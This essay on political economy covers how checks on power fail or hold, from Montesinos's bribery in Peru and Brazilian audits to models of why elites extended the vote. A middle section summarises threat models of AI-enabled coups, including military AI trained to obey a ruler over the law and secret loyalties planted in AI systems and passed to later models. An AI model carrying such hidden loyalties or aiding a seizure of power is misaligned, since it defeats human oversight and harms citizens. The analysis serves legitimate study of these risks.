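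A dishonest treasurer can attack any of these conditions. He can keep a second set of books, change the rules so that only he may call a meeting, or pay the accountant to keep quiet. Suppose the accountant has an 80% chance of noticing a theft, an 80% chance of then being able to act, and an 80% chance of choosing to. The treasurer gets caught about half the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. If a bribe cuts only the accountant's willingness, to 10%, the treasurer gets caught about 6% of the time. So a powerful actor can disable a check by attacking whichever condition is easiest to break. A second, independent accountant would help, because the treasurer would have to get past both.

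### What Montesinos paid

In the 1990s Peru had opposition parties, regular elections, a presidential term limit, legal safeguards for judges and a free press. Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief, nevertheless ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori, largely by bribing the people who were supposed to restrain them both. He demanded receipts and filmed people taking the money. After the regime fell, these records gave economists very rare evidence of how much it cost to buy off the checks on a government. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the size of the bribes to work out which check mattered most. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to secure a third term for Fujimori.

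| Whom he bribed | Usual bribe per month | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Opposition legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for all politicians | Ten of 69 |
| Owners of the three best-paid television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels | Every widely watched channel |

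The total for judges is partly a guess because their records are incomplete. The channel with the largest audience received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. In return for $500,000 a month, Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and agreed to show nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval.

A ruler who pays $3 million a month to control television presumably thinks that control is worth at least that much. The price of a bribe is therefore a minimum estimate of what controlling a check is worth to the regime. It could be worth more, because the price also depends on how easily the ruler can find someone else to take the bribe.

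Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos could make up the difference with any ten opposition members, so he could pass over anyone who asked for too much. He bought twelve, so that no single defector could deprive him of his majority, and paid five more to stay in their parties as informants. Judges were also easy to replace. By 1997, 73% of them held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. Television was different, because a single popular channel that refused his money could expose the bribery by itself. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what the channel's silence was worth to Montesinos.

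Judges mattered to the regime even though their bribes were low. Judges on the elections board overrode the constitution to let Fujimori stand for a third term. Judges also helped the regime control television. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, broadcast reports about Montesinos's income and the torture of secret-police agents, and said he had turned down a bribe of $19 million. The government stripped him of his citizenship, which barred him from owning a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos.

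McMillan and Zoido give another reason for television's high price. Citizens can bring down a government if enough of them act together, but each has little reason to protest alone. When an abuse is shown on television, everyone learns of it and knows that others have too. A simpler explanation is that channel owners were too rich to be tempted by a few thousand dollars. That probably explains part of the difference, but the channels were heavily in debt, so their owners needed money too.

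Montesinos left one private channel unbribed, a cable station called Channel N with only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 opposition politicians obtained a tape of him paying the congressman Alberto Kouri $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. The bribed channels then began showing it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

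Exposing abuses of power doesn't always bring down a government. It helped do so in Peru in 2000, but the economy there was already weak, and a rigged election a few months earlier had set off street protests. In Ukraine that same year, an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma telling officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting. Thousands of people demonstrated, but they couldn't remove Kuchma, who waited out the protests.

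### Why many outlets cost more to silence than one

Each of Peru's channels could demand a high price because Montesinos needed all of them. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat 2006) models this. A government gains *r* from staying in office, and *n* media outlets have all found proof of its misconduct. An outlet that publishes alone earns *a* from its audience. If several publish, they share *a*. The government can pay outlets to keep quiet, and each unit of benefit to an outlet costs the government *τ*. *τ* is higher when favours are hard to pass on, for instance because the owner has no other business that a minister could help.

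If every other outlet stays silent, the last one can have the whole audience by publishing. To keep it quiet, the government must give it the full a, at a cost of τ × a. This is true of every outlet, so the government buys them all only if

```
n × τ × a  ≤  r
```

Suppose that staying in office is worth 10 to the government, the whole audience is worth 2 to the press, and τ is 1. Silencing one outlet costs 2 and silencing five costs 10, which the government is still willing to pay. Silencing six would cost 12, so it gives up and the press stays free. The cost rises with each outlet, even though the outlets share the same audience and together lose only 2 by staying silent, because the government has to pay each one as if it were the only one with the story.

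The number of independent owners matters more than the number of titles. If two people owned three outlets each, the government would have to buy only those two, for a total of 4. Making favours harder to pass on also protects the press. If this raises τ to 2, the government can afford to silence only two independent outlets. A larger prize has the opposite effect. If staying in power were worth 100, the government could afford to silence 50 outlets at the original τ. A transition that makes power more valuable may therefore let the government silence a press that previously had enough independent owners to stay free.

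The model may overstate each outlet's power, because it assumes that a single honest report informs every voter. Channel N needed help to reach most Peruvians. Besley and Prat also assume that outlets can't invent stories, but the tabloids Montesinos controlled filled their pages with slander about journalists who investigated the government. If such slander discredits a true report, the ruler may not need to suppress it.

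Data from 88 countries are consistent with the model. Where the state owned a large share of the leading newspapers, heads of government had been in office for about 12 years on average, compared with five elsewhere. Corruption was also higher, at 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.4. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and don't claim that it shows causation. Long tenure could itself lead to state ownership, because rulers who stay in power longer have more time to acquire newspapers.

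A lack of scandals is also hard to interpret. In a version of the model where politicians choose how much to steal, a country may have few scandals either because its press deters theft or because the government has bought the press.

### What elections and audits achieve

Peru shows what happens when a ruler sets out to disable every check, but Brazil offers better evidence of what ordinary checks achieve when left intact. Its federal government picks municipalities by lottery, audits how they spent federal money and publishes the results. Mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so economists can compare mayors who can still be re-elected with those who can't.

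Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% fewer resources than mayors in their last term. Voters, not the lottery, decided which mayors were in their last term, and those mayors had also had longer to learn how to steal, so this comparison isn't as clean as a randomised experiment.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (2007), found that the share misappropriated was 57% larger under mayors in their last term. Expressed the same way, the 2010 estimate is about 37%.

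The prospect of re-election restrained mayors more where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. This seems odd if voters need information to hold a mayor to account. One possible explanation is that a mayor watched by radio reporters or an active judge has to behave even in his last term, so the chance of re-election adds less. If so, one check can partly make up for the weakness of another. In Peru the checks failed together, probably because Montesinos was attacking all of them at once and could use a captured court against a television channel.

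Voters respond when they learn what an audit found. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2006), Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that auditors happened to visit before an election with those they visited afterwards. Publishing the results significantly affected the re-election of mayors the auditors had found corrupt. According to an abstract quoted in DemocracySpot's *Does access to information enhance accountability?*, an incumbent's chance of re-election fell by about 20% on average, and by more in places with a radio station.

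An audit can also change what a municipality does afterwards. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) tested this by comparing audited municipalities that had been audited before with those that had not. The lottery decided which had been audited before, so the comparison is good evidence of what an audit causes. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the data covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so nearly 300 were repeat audits. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

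The audits reduced corruption, but only modestly. In a 2016 draft, Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimated that 30% of the audited money had been diverted. An 8% cut would lower that to just under 28%. They attribute most of the reduction to mayors' fear of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution. An audit can expose theft, but much of its value depends on a prosecutor who can act and a court the mayor doesn't control.

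### Keeping the policy after losing the vote

A society can also extend formal power to more people without changing who gets what. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain how an elite that loses formal power can keep its policies by spending more on actual power, for example by lobbying, bribing officials or hiring armed men.

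Suppose a landowning elite wants laws that keep wages low, and those laws would be worth 16 to it. In this simplified example, its chance of getting them is

```
x / (1 + x)
```

where x is what the elite spends on actual power, minus the head start that voting rights give everyone else. When nobody else can vote, the head start is 0 and the elite spends 3, which gives it a 75% chance. A fourth unit would raise the chance only to 80%. That is worth 0.8 to the elite and costs 1, so it stops at 3.

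If everyone then gets the vote, ordinary people have a head start of 2. The elite raises its spending from 3 to 5 and still has a 75% chance of getting the laws. It is worse off because it spends more, but the workers' wages are no more likely to rise. The vote would make higher wages more likely only if the head start were larger than 9. The elite would then have to spend more than 12 for a 75% chance of gaining 16, which is worth 12 on average, so it would do better to give up.

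The southern United States after the Civil War is a leading example of an enormous formal change that, for several generations, did far less than its supporters had hoped. Black men gained the vote, but white landowners and their allies used violence, laws that restricted workers' movement, and later poll taxes and literacy tests to keep labour cheap and Black citizens away from the polls.

The result holds only if the elite can keep buying influence at a reasonable price and its members will pay. Each landowner would prefer the others to pay for the lobbyist, so a small elite with a lot at stake has an advantage over a large one. Limits on political spending, secret ballots and protection from violence all make actual power harder to get. But the model gives a reason for caution when an expected winner accepts a new vote or regulator. The winner may be giving up very little if it can outspend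 whoever gains the formal power.

### The check that needs no law

Montesinos's network included more than 1,600 people. The tape that destroyed it came from one of them, his bookkeeper Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, who had taken it from his office. Rulers have always needed people who might act against them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can work slowly, workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their money, all without a court's permission.

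Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that labour gives people leverage because nobody can take it from them, although a government can lock them up. A leader who needs many helpers therefore can't do whatever he likes.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of helpers can matter. Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 20 has an 82% chance. Real people don't decide independently, because both fear and courage spread. Montesinos kept a much larger network going for years by paying people every month and filming them taking the money.

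A coup can succeed without the support of a whole army. Hadshar notes that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country by controlling information until the other soldiers assumed it had won. The plotters still needed the battalion to obey and the rest of the army to stand aside.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove much of this need for human help. 80,000 Hours describes several ways such a coup might happen. A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey him instead of the law. A company executive could give AI systems a secret loyalty to himself, which they would pass on when they helped train later systems. If governments and armies then bought those systems, he could use them to take control. A country or company with much better hacking tools than its rivals could seize or disable many military systems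 at once.

Some of these routes are more speculative than others. Nobody knows how hard it would be to hide an AI system's loyalty through years of testing and retraining. Training a system to obey its commander doesn't require secrecy, and a government could present it as ordinary military discipline.

AI could also weaken the smaller refusals that obstruct a government without bringing it down. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines a government sending AI tax inspectors after its political opponents. Unlike human officials, the AI inspectors wouldn't leak the order or resign. Each inspection might look lawful by itself, so a court would have trouble seeing the pattern unless someone inside reported it.

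### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people can lose their influence without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have a reason to serve their citizens because they need human cooperation, and that this need can disappear step by step as businesses and ministries replace workers with AI. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it.

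Hadshar compares this with countries that rely on oil revenue. Some governments that get most of their revenue from a single resource need very little work from their citizens and treat them badly. Norway also has oil but remains a democracy. By her rough figures, oil provides 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

Norway may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or because 70% of its revenue still comes from elsewhere. The first explanation would be encouraging for democracies that are about to adopt AI, but the second would be much less so if AI came to supply nearly all of their revenue. The comparison is too small to show which explanation is right.

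Retired and unemployed people keep the vote although employers don't need them, so democracies evidently give people political rights for reasons other than their usefulness. Hadshar accepts this objection and doesn't expect a country such as the United States to abolish the vote. She worries that elections would continue but decide less. Candidates might compete over the size of state payments while a few companies influenced who could stand, what people read and the country's foreign policy.

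She also expects governments to share some of the wealth. But people who live on state payments can't withhold anything the state needs if it later cuts those payments. A generous settlement could therefore make everyone richer while removing their means of defending it.

### Rival owners and slow armies

Power might stay divided if trailing developers catch up with the leader and several companies or states have AI of similar quality. Besley and Prat's reasoning gives this some support. A company planning to seize power would have to evade or buy off every rival that could detect and expose the plan, which gets harder as the number of independent rivals grows.

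Rivals are a weaker check on each other when they rent the same computers or use the same underlying AI, because they are less independent than they look. Even rivals that do restrain each other may leave everyone else without influence. Hadshar describes a future in which a fairly broad set of organisations makes the important decisions and elections no longer matter much. That would be better than rule by one person, but it wouldn't restore the leverage workers lose when their labour is no longer needed.

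Slow adoption may give people more time to respond. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that armies often buy new technology slowly, because existing suppliers resist being replaced and officers distrust what they don't understand. Hadshar replied that fear of a rival can make them hurry, as it did with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in a few years. She also worries about slowness itself, because an army that delays for years and then rushes may have had little practice in testing such systems. Nor would the army need to automate everything, since a small automated force might be enough for a coup.

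Hadshar only partly answers the objection. If governments take 20 years to adopt AI instead of two, courts and legislatures have more time to find out what can go wrong, and thousands of officials can still refuse. The delay helps only if someone uses it to write rules and test the systems.

Someone planning to seize power also has less reason to use AI if it might turn on him, as 80,000 Hours notes. This check would disappear if researchers learned to make AI reliably obedient, unless they also made it refuse some orders.

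### Checks that use AI

Barak suggests using AI for oversight. An auditor can miss a crime buried in a million pages, but an AI system could read them all. A government could also let such a system examine secret files and then erase its memory, which it can't do with a human inspector. Legislatures, courts and journalists would need access to powerful AI to benefit from this. Barak warns that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to restrain.

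Using AI for oversight would mostly help people detect abuse. The people who receive its findings must still be able and willing to act on them, and Brazil's audits seem to have worked mainly because mayors feared the consequences. Overseers also need an AI system they can trust. Hadshar warns that if one company is far ahead, the only AI capable of checking its products may be its own.

One could instead train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. 80,000 Hours lists training AI to follow the law among the promising measures. Barak thinks relying on an AI's good character would be a mistake, because a system working inside a secret facility may know too little to recognise a seizure of power. He also objects to letting AI leak secrets when it judges that to be right, because he thinks AI shouldn't make such decisions.

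A fixed rule against obeying certain orders would leave less to the AI's judgment. If the rule worked, it could be a stronger check than human conscience, because a thousand copies of the same system would all refuse. But if it failed in one copy, it would probably fail in all of them. Whoever could retrain the system could also remove the rule from every copy at once, which would be much easier than replacing a thousand reluctant soldiers.

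### When safety controls concentrate power

Some measures meant to make AI safer also reduce the number of people who control it. If only one developer were allowed to build the most powerful systems, it wouldn't have to cut corners to beat a competitor, and criminals would have fewer chances to misuse the technology. But the developer, or the official who supervised it, would control AI that nobody else could match. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so.

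Barak favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable dangers, and opposes reserving advanced AI for a small group. He works at Harvard and at OpenAI, which has an interest in selling AI widely, though he writes that he speaks for neither. His concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on that interest. But narrow restrictions are weakest against a danger that nobody can measure in time, because the rule may come after the harm.

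The conflict is sharper over who may use a dangerous system than over who may inspect one. 80,000 Hours suggests that when wide access is unsafe, developers could share their best systems with several trusted bodies, such as the legislature and outside auditors. Few people could then use the technology, but several bodies could find and report misconduct. A ruler would have to silence all of them if each could publish its findings without the others' permission, but would only have to control one safety agency if they all needed its approval.

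## Why elites gave up their monopoly of the vote

During the nineteenth century, elites in much of Western Europe gave the vote to people who could use it to tax them. Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time through a Parliament that the old electorate had chosen. If elites share power only late or under pressure, we need to know what the pressure was and why they responded with votes instead of money.

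Acemoglu and Robinson give the best-known answer in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, and that offering money instead would have failed because the poor would not have trusted the payments to continue, while they could trust the right to vote to last.

### Why a promise of money fails

Suppose dockers can shut a harbour in only one week of the year, when the grain fleet arrives. They threaten to strike, and the owner offers them a permanent pay rise. He may mean it, but once the grain is ashore he can cut wages without risking a shutdown. The dockers know this, so they value the offer at one week's extra pay. If that isn't enough, they strike, although both sides would have preferred the permanent rise.

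This is the commitment problem. Even if the owner means what he promises, the dockers have to judge what he will want to do next month. A company's promise to share its profits after it has won a market raises the same doubt. The dockers might believe an offer that still bound the owner after the fleet had left, such as a majority on the committee that sets wages. That would give them formal power all year, long after their week of actual power had ended. It would also cost the owner much more than one week's pay rise, so he offers it only if nothing cheaper will do.

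Besides votes, *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) lists constitutional social rights and automatic stabilisers as possible devices. Automatic stabilisers are payments, such as unemployment benefit, that rise in a recession without a new decision. Both help only if the elite can't easily repeal them.

### The model

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a share λ of the population, more than half, is poor. Each poor person owns capital h, each rich person owns more, and the average is H. The state taxes all market income at one rate and pays everyone the same sum, which moves money from rich to poor. A unit of capital earns A per period in the market and a smaller amount, B, at home, where the state can't tax it. If the tax rate rose above (A − B)/A, everyone would take their capital home, so no government sets a higher rate.

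At the start of each period, everyone learns whether the poor can revolt, which they can with probability q. The elite then either extends the vote or sets the tax itself, and the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it leaves only a share μ of the capital intact, which the poor divide among themselves, and the rich get nothing. If the elite extends the vote, the poor majority chooses the highest workable tax from then on, and the elite can't take the vote back.

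A poor person's income per period is therefore:

```
No transfers:    A × h
Revolution:      μ × A × H / λ
Democracy:       B × h + (A - B) × H
```

People value next period's income at β times the same income now, so a permanent income is worth 1/(1 − β) times one period's income.

When the poor can't revolt, the elite pays them nothing. Suppose it pays the highest possible transfer whenever they can. At the moment of a threat, a poor person's prospects are then worth

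```
[ B × h + (A - B) × H  -  β × (1 - q) × (A - B) × (H - h) ] / (1 - β)
```

The subtracted term is the money the poor expect to miss out on in quiet periods. It shrinks as threats become more frequent and disappears if q is 1, so transfers are then worth as much as the vote.

Take an invented society in which 80% of people are poor. Each poor person has capital of 1 and each rich person has 16, so the average is 4. Let A be 1, B 0.7 and β 0.9, and let 30% of the capital survive a revolution. The highest workable tax rate is 30%. Seen from a period in which the poor can revolt, the outcomes are worth:

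| Outcome | To each poor person | To each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers and no revolution | 10 | 160 |
| Revolution | 15 | 0 |
| The elite extends the vote | 19 | 124 |
| The highest transfer at every threat | 10.9 + 8.1q | 156.4 − 32.4q |

If the elite does nothing, the poor revolt, because a revolution is worth 15 to them and the status quo only 10. A single transfer would raise the 10 only to 10.9. If the elite makes transfers at every threat, and threats occur with frequency q, the poor get 10.9 + 8.1q, which equals the 15 from a revolution when q is about 0.51. In the original result, an elite that faces threats more often than this makes the transfers and keeps its power. If threats are rarer, the transfers are worth less to the poor than a revolution, so the elite extends the vote, which leaves it with 124 instead of nothing.

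So the poor are less likely to get the vote if they can threaten the elite often. If q is 0.8, they can count on being paid again soon, and a tax of about 20% at each threat is enough to prevent a revolt. The poor need the vote most when their next chance to revolt may be a generation away.

The model makes several simplifying assumptions. All the poor join the revolution, because those who stay at home can be excluded from the spoils, and none of them worry that the others won't turn up. The elite also can't build a reputation for keeping its word. Acemoglu and Robinson relax the last assumption in an appendix, where the poor can punish a broken promise at the next threat. Transfers then prevent revolution over a wider range of q, but the elite still extends the vote when threats are very rare.

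### The flaw in the original result

Suppose that q is 0.3. In the original result, the elite then extends the vote at the first threat. But if the poor are sure that it would also extend the vote at the next threat, the elite does better to make one payment now and wait. The poor would get 1.9 this period and expect a vote worth 19 at the next threat. Together these are worth about 17.5 to them, more than the 15 they would get from a revolution, so they accept.

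But the elite can reason the same way at every later threat, so the vote never comes. Once the poor realise this, they expect only the transfers, which are worth 13.3, and they revolt. If everyone expects the elite always to extend the vote, or never to extend it, that expectation will be wrong.

One transfer followed by the vote at the next threat is enough to prevent revolution when

```
0.9 + (1 + 17.1q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)  ≥  15
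```

which holds when q is above about 0.09. In this example, then, certain extension survives only if threats are very rare.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction, and Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures, gives a result with three regions. Between the region where transfers suffice and the region where the elite certainly extends the vote, there is a middle one where it does so only with some probability and revolutions can happen. In that region, the elite extends the vote just often enough that the poor are indifferent between taking a transfer and revolting. The poor revolt just often enough that the elite is indifferent between paying them and giving up power. In the example, this works out as follows:

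| Chance of a threat each period | Original result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The elite extends the vote | The elite extends the vote |
| 20% | The elite extends the vote | At each threat, a 34% chance of the vote and a 5% chance of revolution |
| 40% | The elite extends the vote | At each threat, a 6% chance of the vote and a 3% chance of revolution |
| 80% | The elite pays transfers | The elite pays transfers |

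The correction keeps the central idea that elites extend the vote when nobody would believe a promise of anything less. But an elite may now hold out through several threats before extending it, and some wait too long. When the chance of a threat is 40%, about a third of these societies end in revolution, even though nobody has miscalculated.

In the model, democracy is still all or nothing. Extending the vote to only some of the poor has no intermediate effect, because either the poor become a majority of voters, with the same results as full democracy, or they are too few to guarantee any transfers. Real elites have often extended the vote to one group at a time. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020), a reply to the correction, treats democratisation as a matter of degree.

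### When the elite can use soldiers

The elite in the example has no army to use against a revolt. Acemoglu's lectures add repression, which always prevents a revolution but costs everyone a share of that period's income. In that version, elites extend the vote only if repression is costly enough.

If the chance of a threat is 5%, the elite would never extend the vote as long as it could rely on its soldiers. Democracy costs each rich person 36 in total, while repression at every threat, now and later, costs at most about 23, even if it destroys all income while it lasts. If the chance of a threat is 80%, the elite would have to repress the poor nearly all the time, so it pays them instead unless repression costs less than about 15% of income.

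So the theory depends heavily on whether soldiers obey. An elite that doubts its troops has a reason to share power, and it loses that reason if it gets a force that can't refuse orders. Hadshar and others fear that AI could end human soldiers' leverage, and on this theory that would be more serious than losing one check among many.

Acemoglu also concludes that democracy is most likely when inequality is moderate. In a very equal society the poor have little to gain from revolution, and in a very unequal one the rich have so much to lose from democracy that they prefer to fight.

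### Britain in 1832

The years before the Reform Act of 1832 were violent. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that took their winter work. Earl Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament that he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and Acemoglu and Robinson quote him as evidence that fear drove the reform.

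*Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) argues that the original paper misreads Grey and makes errors in presenting the evidence. The paper's quotation from Grey joins separate fragments, which is a reason for caution. Even as printed, the words can have a milder meaning. Someone can repair a roof to prevent the need for a new one without expecting it to fall in that night. Grey was also trying to win over opponents who valued the old order, so he had a reason to present his bill as the safe choice, whatever his own motives.

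Election results are more useful evidence here than speeches. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency. The riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and constituencies with more of them nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. These voters already had the franchise, so the violence seems to have led some people whose votes reform would dilute to support it. The results don't show their motives, since a farmer who watched his neighbour's ricks burn might have backed reform out of fear or because he decided that the system was unjust.

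So Osborne's criticism weakens one piece of evidence for the threat theory without refuting it. A bigger difficulty is that the Act didn't give the labourers the vote. By Acemoglu and Robinson's figures, it raised the electorate to 813,000 and left 23 million people without a vote. The new voters were mostly middle-class, and 123 constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters each. The riots may well have frightened the elite into acting, but the reform can't have been a promise to redistribute to the poor, because the poor gained no means of enforcing it. It makes more sense as a way to win over the middle class before it joined forces with the workers.

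### When fear faded and returned

The following decades fit the threat theory better, because people who might have revolted did gain formal power. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons was largely hostile because, as a historian quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson puts it, "it saw no need for it". The economy then turned down sharply, campaigners founded two reform organisations in 1864 and 1865, and crowds rioted in Hyde Park in July 1866. The Act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave workers a majority in every urban constituency.

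Party rivalry also played a part. In 1866 the Conservatives, led in the Commons by Benjamin Disraeli, joined right-wing Liberals to defeat a Liberal reform bill as too generous. A year later Disraeli, now in a minority government, passed a more radical one. Some historians think he hoped grateful new voters would choose his party, though it lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this was his motive, because the Act raised the number of voters by 145% in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak, but only 45% in the counties, where they were strong.

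One explanation is that both parties expected reform and each wanted to be the one to write it. Disraeli limited the transfer of seats from the counties to the boroughs. Mexico's PRI did something similar when it gave the Supreme Court independence but kept the judges from reviewing its electoral rules.

Elsewhere in Europe, extensions of the vote also followed wars and unrest. France adopted universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, when workers in the streets of Paris forced Republican leaders to concede it. In 1850 the government took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and a coup followed in 1851. A vote is therefore a better promise than a payment only where the elite would struggle to take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson expect taking it away to become harder once parties have formed around the new voters.

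Sweden's Conservatives resisted full democracy until November 1918, when an economic crisis at home and revolutions in Russia and Germany made worker protests look dangerous. Sweden hadn't fought in the war, so the Conservatives' fear came as much from what had happened in neighbouring countries as from Sweden's own army or workers.

Germany had Europe's largest socialist party and a strong labour movement, yet its elite kept control until 1918. In the 1880s Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance while keeping a ban on the socialist party in force. The model predicts this when the poor can often threaten revolt, and the corrected version still does. But nobody measured how often German workers could have revolted, and inferring frequent threats from the party's size, once the outcome is known, is a weak test. German men over 25 also had the vote from the early 1870s, but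 they couldn't use it to change the government because the parliament they elected couldn't appoint ministers.

Aidt and Jensen ran a broader test, using franchise extensions across Europe from 1820 to 1938. *Crisis without Collapse* cites their finding that extensions followed signs of revolutionary threat. Acemoglu explains that they related the share of adults who could vote to the threat of revolution, controlling for the previous share and for lasting differences between countries. Because unrest and reform can cause each other, they also used events in neighbouring countries as an outside source of variation in the threat. That helps, but a revolution in a neighbouring country spreads ideas as well as fear, and an elite might extend the vote because its citizens had come to expect it.

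### Could elites have wanted a wider vote?

Elites may have extended the vote because they came to believe that excluding most people was wrong. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the timing doesn't fit, since educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine for decades before most of them gave anything up. They do accept this explanation for women's suffrage in Britain, where they think the threat of revolution was small and the reform cost the rich little. But Emmeline Pankhurst, who led the suffragettes, said that "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised", and her followers cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations.

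The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that many members of the elite gained from a wider vote, because it made politicians offer public services instead of private favours. Suppose a town has ten voters and a budget of 1,000. A candidate who promises six of them favours worth about 167 each will beat a rival who promises a waterworks worth 150 to everyone. But a voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the six can expect only 100 on average, so he would prefer the waterworks. If 1,000 people could vote, favours for a majority of 501 would be worth only about 2 each, so the waterworks would win, and each of the original ten voters would get 150 instead of an average of 100.

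One alternative that Acemoglu finds credible is that elites extended the vote to get better public services. Britain's growing, filthy cities gave its elite good reason to want sewers and clean water, and state spending did rise after the reforms. But the theory that elites feared revolt also predicts higher spending, so the rise doesn't show which motive mattered more. The two theories differ over timing, because an elite that wanted waterworks could have extended the vote without waiting for a riot.

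*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) makes the related argument that elites may grant secure ownership to encourage investment, even if nobody threatens them. It adds that an elite from a minority group has weaker incentives to make this promise binding, so extending rights is harder in a divided society.

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, question who was afraid of whom. In their account, a rising class of merchants and manufacturers feared that the landed elite would seize its wealth, and it wanted political power as protection. These people rebel if

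```
p × (value of democracy - value of autocracy)  >  cost of rebelling
```

where p is their chance of winning. As industry grows, they have more to lose under autocracy and a better chance of winning, so both parts of the left-hand side rise. If land ownership becomes more concentrated, the landed elite gets stronger and also has more to lose from taxes on land, which it can't move or hide.

Their theory therefore predicts that unequal landholding hinders democracy and that unequal incomes help it, because unequal incomes usually mean that a new middle class is pulling away from the poor. Ansell and Samuels report that tests with two sets of inequality data support both predictions. They also compare Britain in 1867, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.51, to China in 1880, which had one of 0.24. (The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has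 all of it.) Britain democratised and China didn't, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that this comparison is only an illustration.

This account fits 1832 better than the original franchise model, because the new voters were middle-class. It fits 1867 less well, since Acemoglu and Robinson find little evidence that Britain's middle classes wanted workers to vote. Lord Elcho, a Liberal who opposed reform in 1866, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". The groups enfranchised in 1832 may have been as unwilling to share power as those who had admitted them.

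Later democratisations are even more varied. The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined transitions of recent decades case by case and found that conflict between rich and poor drove only some of them. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) notes that they also link a country's democratic prospects to the capacity of its state and its institutions. A theory based on nineteenth-century Europe may explain little about a military government that hands over power because its officers have quarrelled.

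### Democracy by mistake

All these theories assume that the elite, or part of it, chose to give way. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, tested that assumption against the history of democratisation since 1800. He concluded that deliberate choice could explain up to a third of the cases. In about two-thirds, rulers trying to keep power made mistakes that weakened their hold on it. Some called elections they expected to win, or started wars and lost them. Others ignored unrest until it overthrew them, began small reforms they could not control, or picked a successor who turned out to be a democrat.

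If Treisman is right, most democratisations provide almost no evidence that elites are willing to share power, and better evidence that people who expect to keep power can be badly wrong, as overconfident rivals were in the simple race model.

His categories overlap with the threat theory, since a ruler who ignores protesters and falls has misjudged a real threat. The corrected model makes the two even harder to separate, because in it an elite can knowingly accept a 3% chance of revolution to keep its power, and lose. A historian would probably call that a blunder, but the same gamble would have looked shrewd in the other 97% of cases. Calling the decision a mistake requires showing that the ruler misread the odds, which is much harder than showing that he lost.

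Treisman also lists theories in which elites trade the vote for something they need, such as citizens' willingness to fight a foreign enemy. That would be a bargain. None of the main European cases here is a clear example of one, although both world wars gave ordinary people more to bargain with. On the five-way scale of concessions, the cases fall roughly like this:

| Case | Closest class | Main complication |
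|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1832 | Conceded under threat | The rioters didn't get the vote |
| Britain, 1867 | Conceded under threat | Both parties also competed to shape the reform |
| Votes for women in Britain | Given freely | Suffragettes used violence, and the change cost the rich little |
| France, 1848 | Conceded under threat | A revolution had already toppled the king |
| Germany, 1918–19 | Conceded under threat | The old rulers had brought the danger on themselves by losing a war |
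| Sweden, 1918 | Conceded under threat | Much of the fear came from events abroad |

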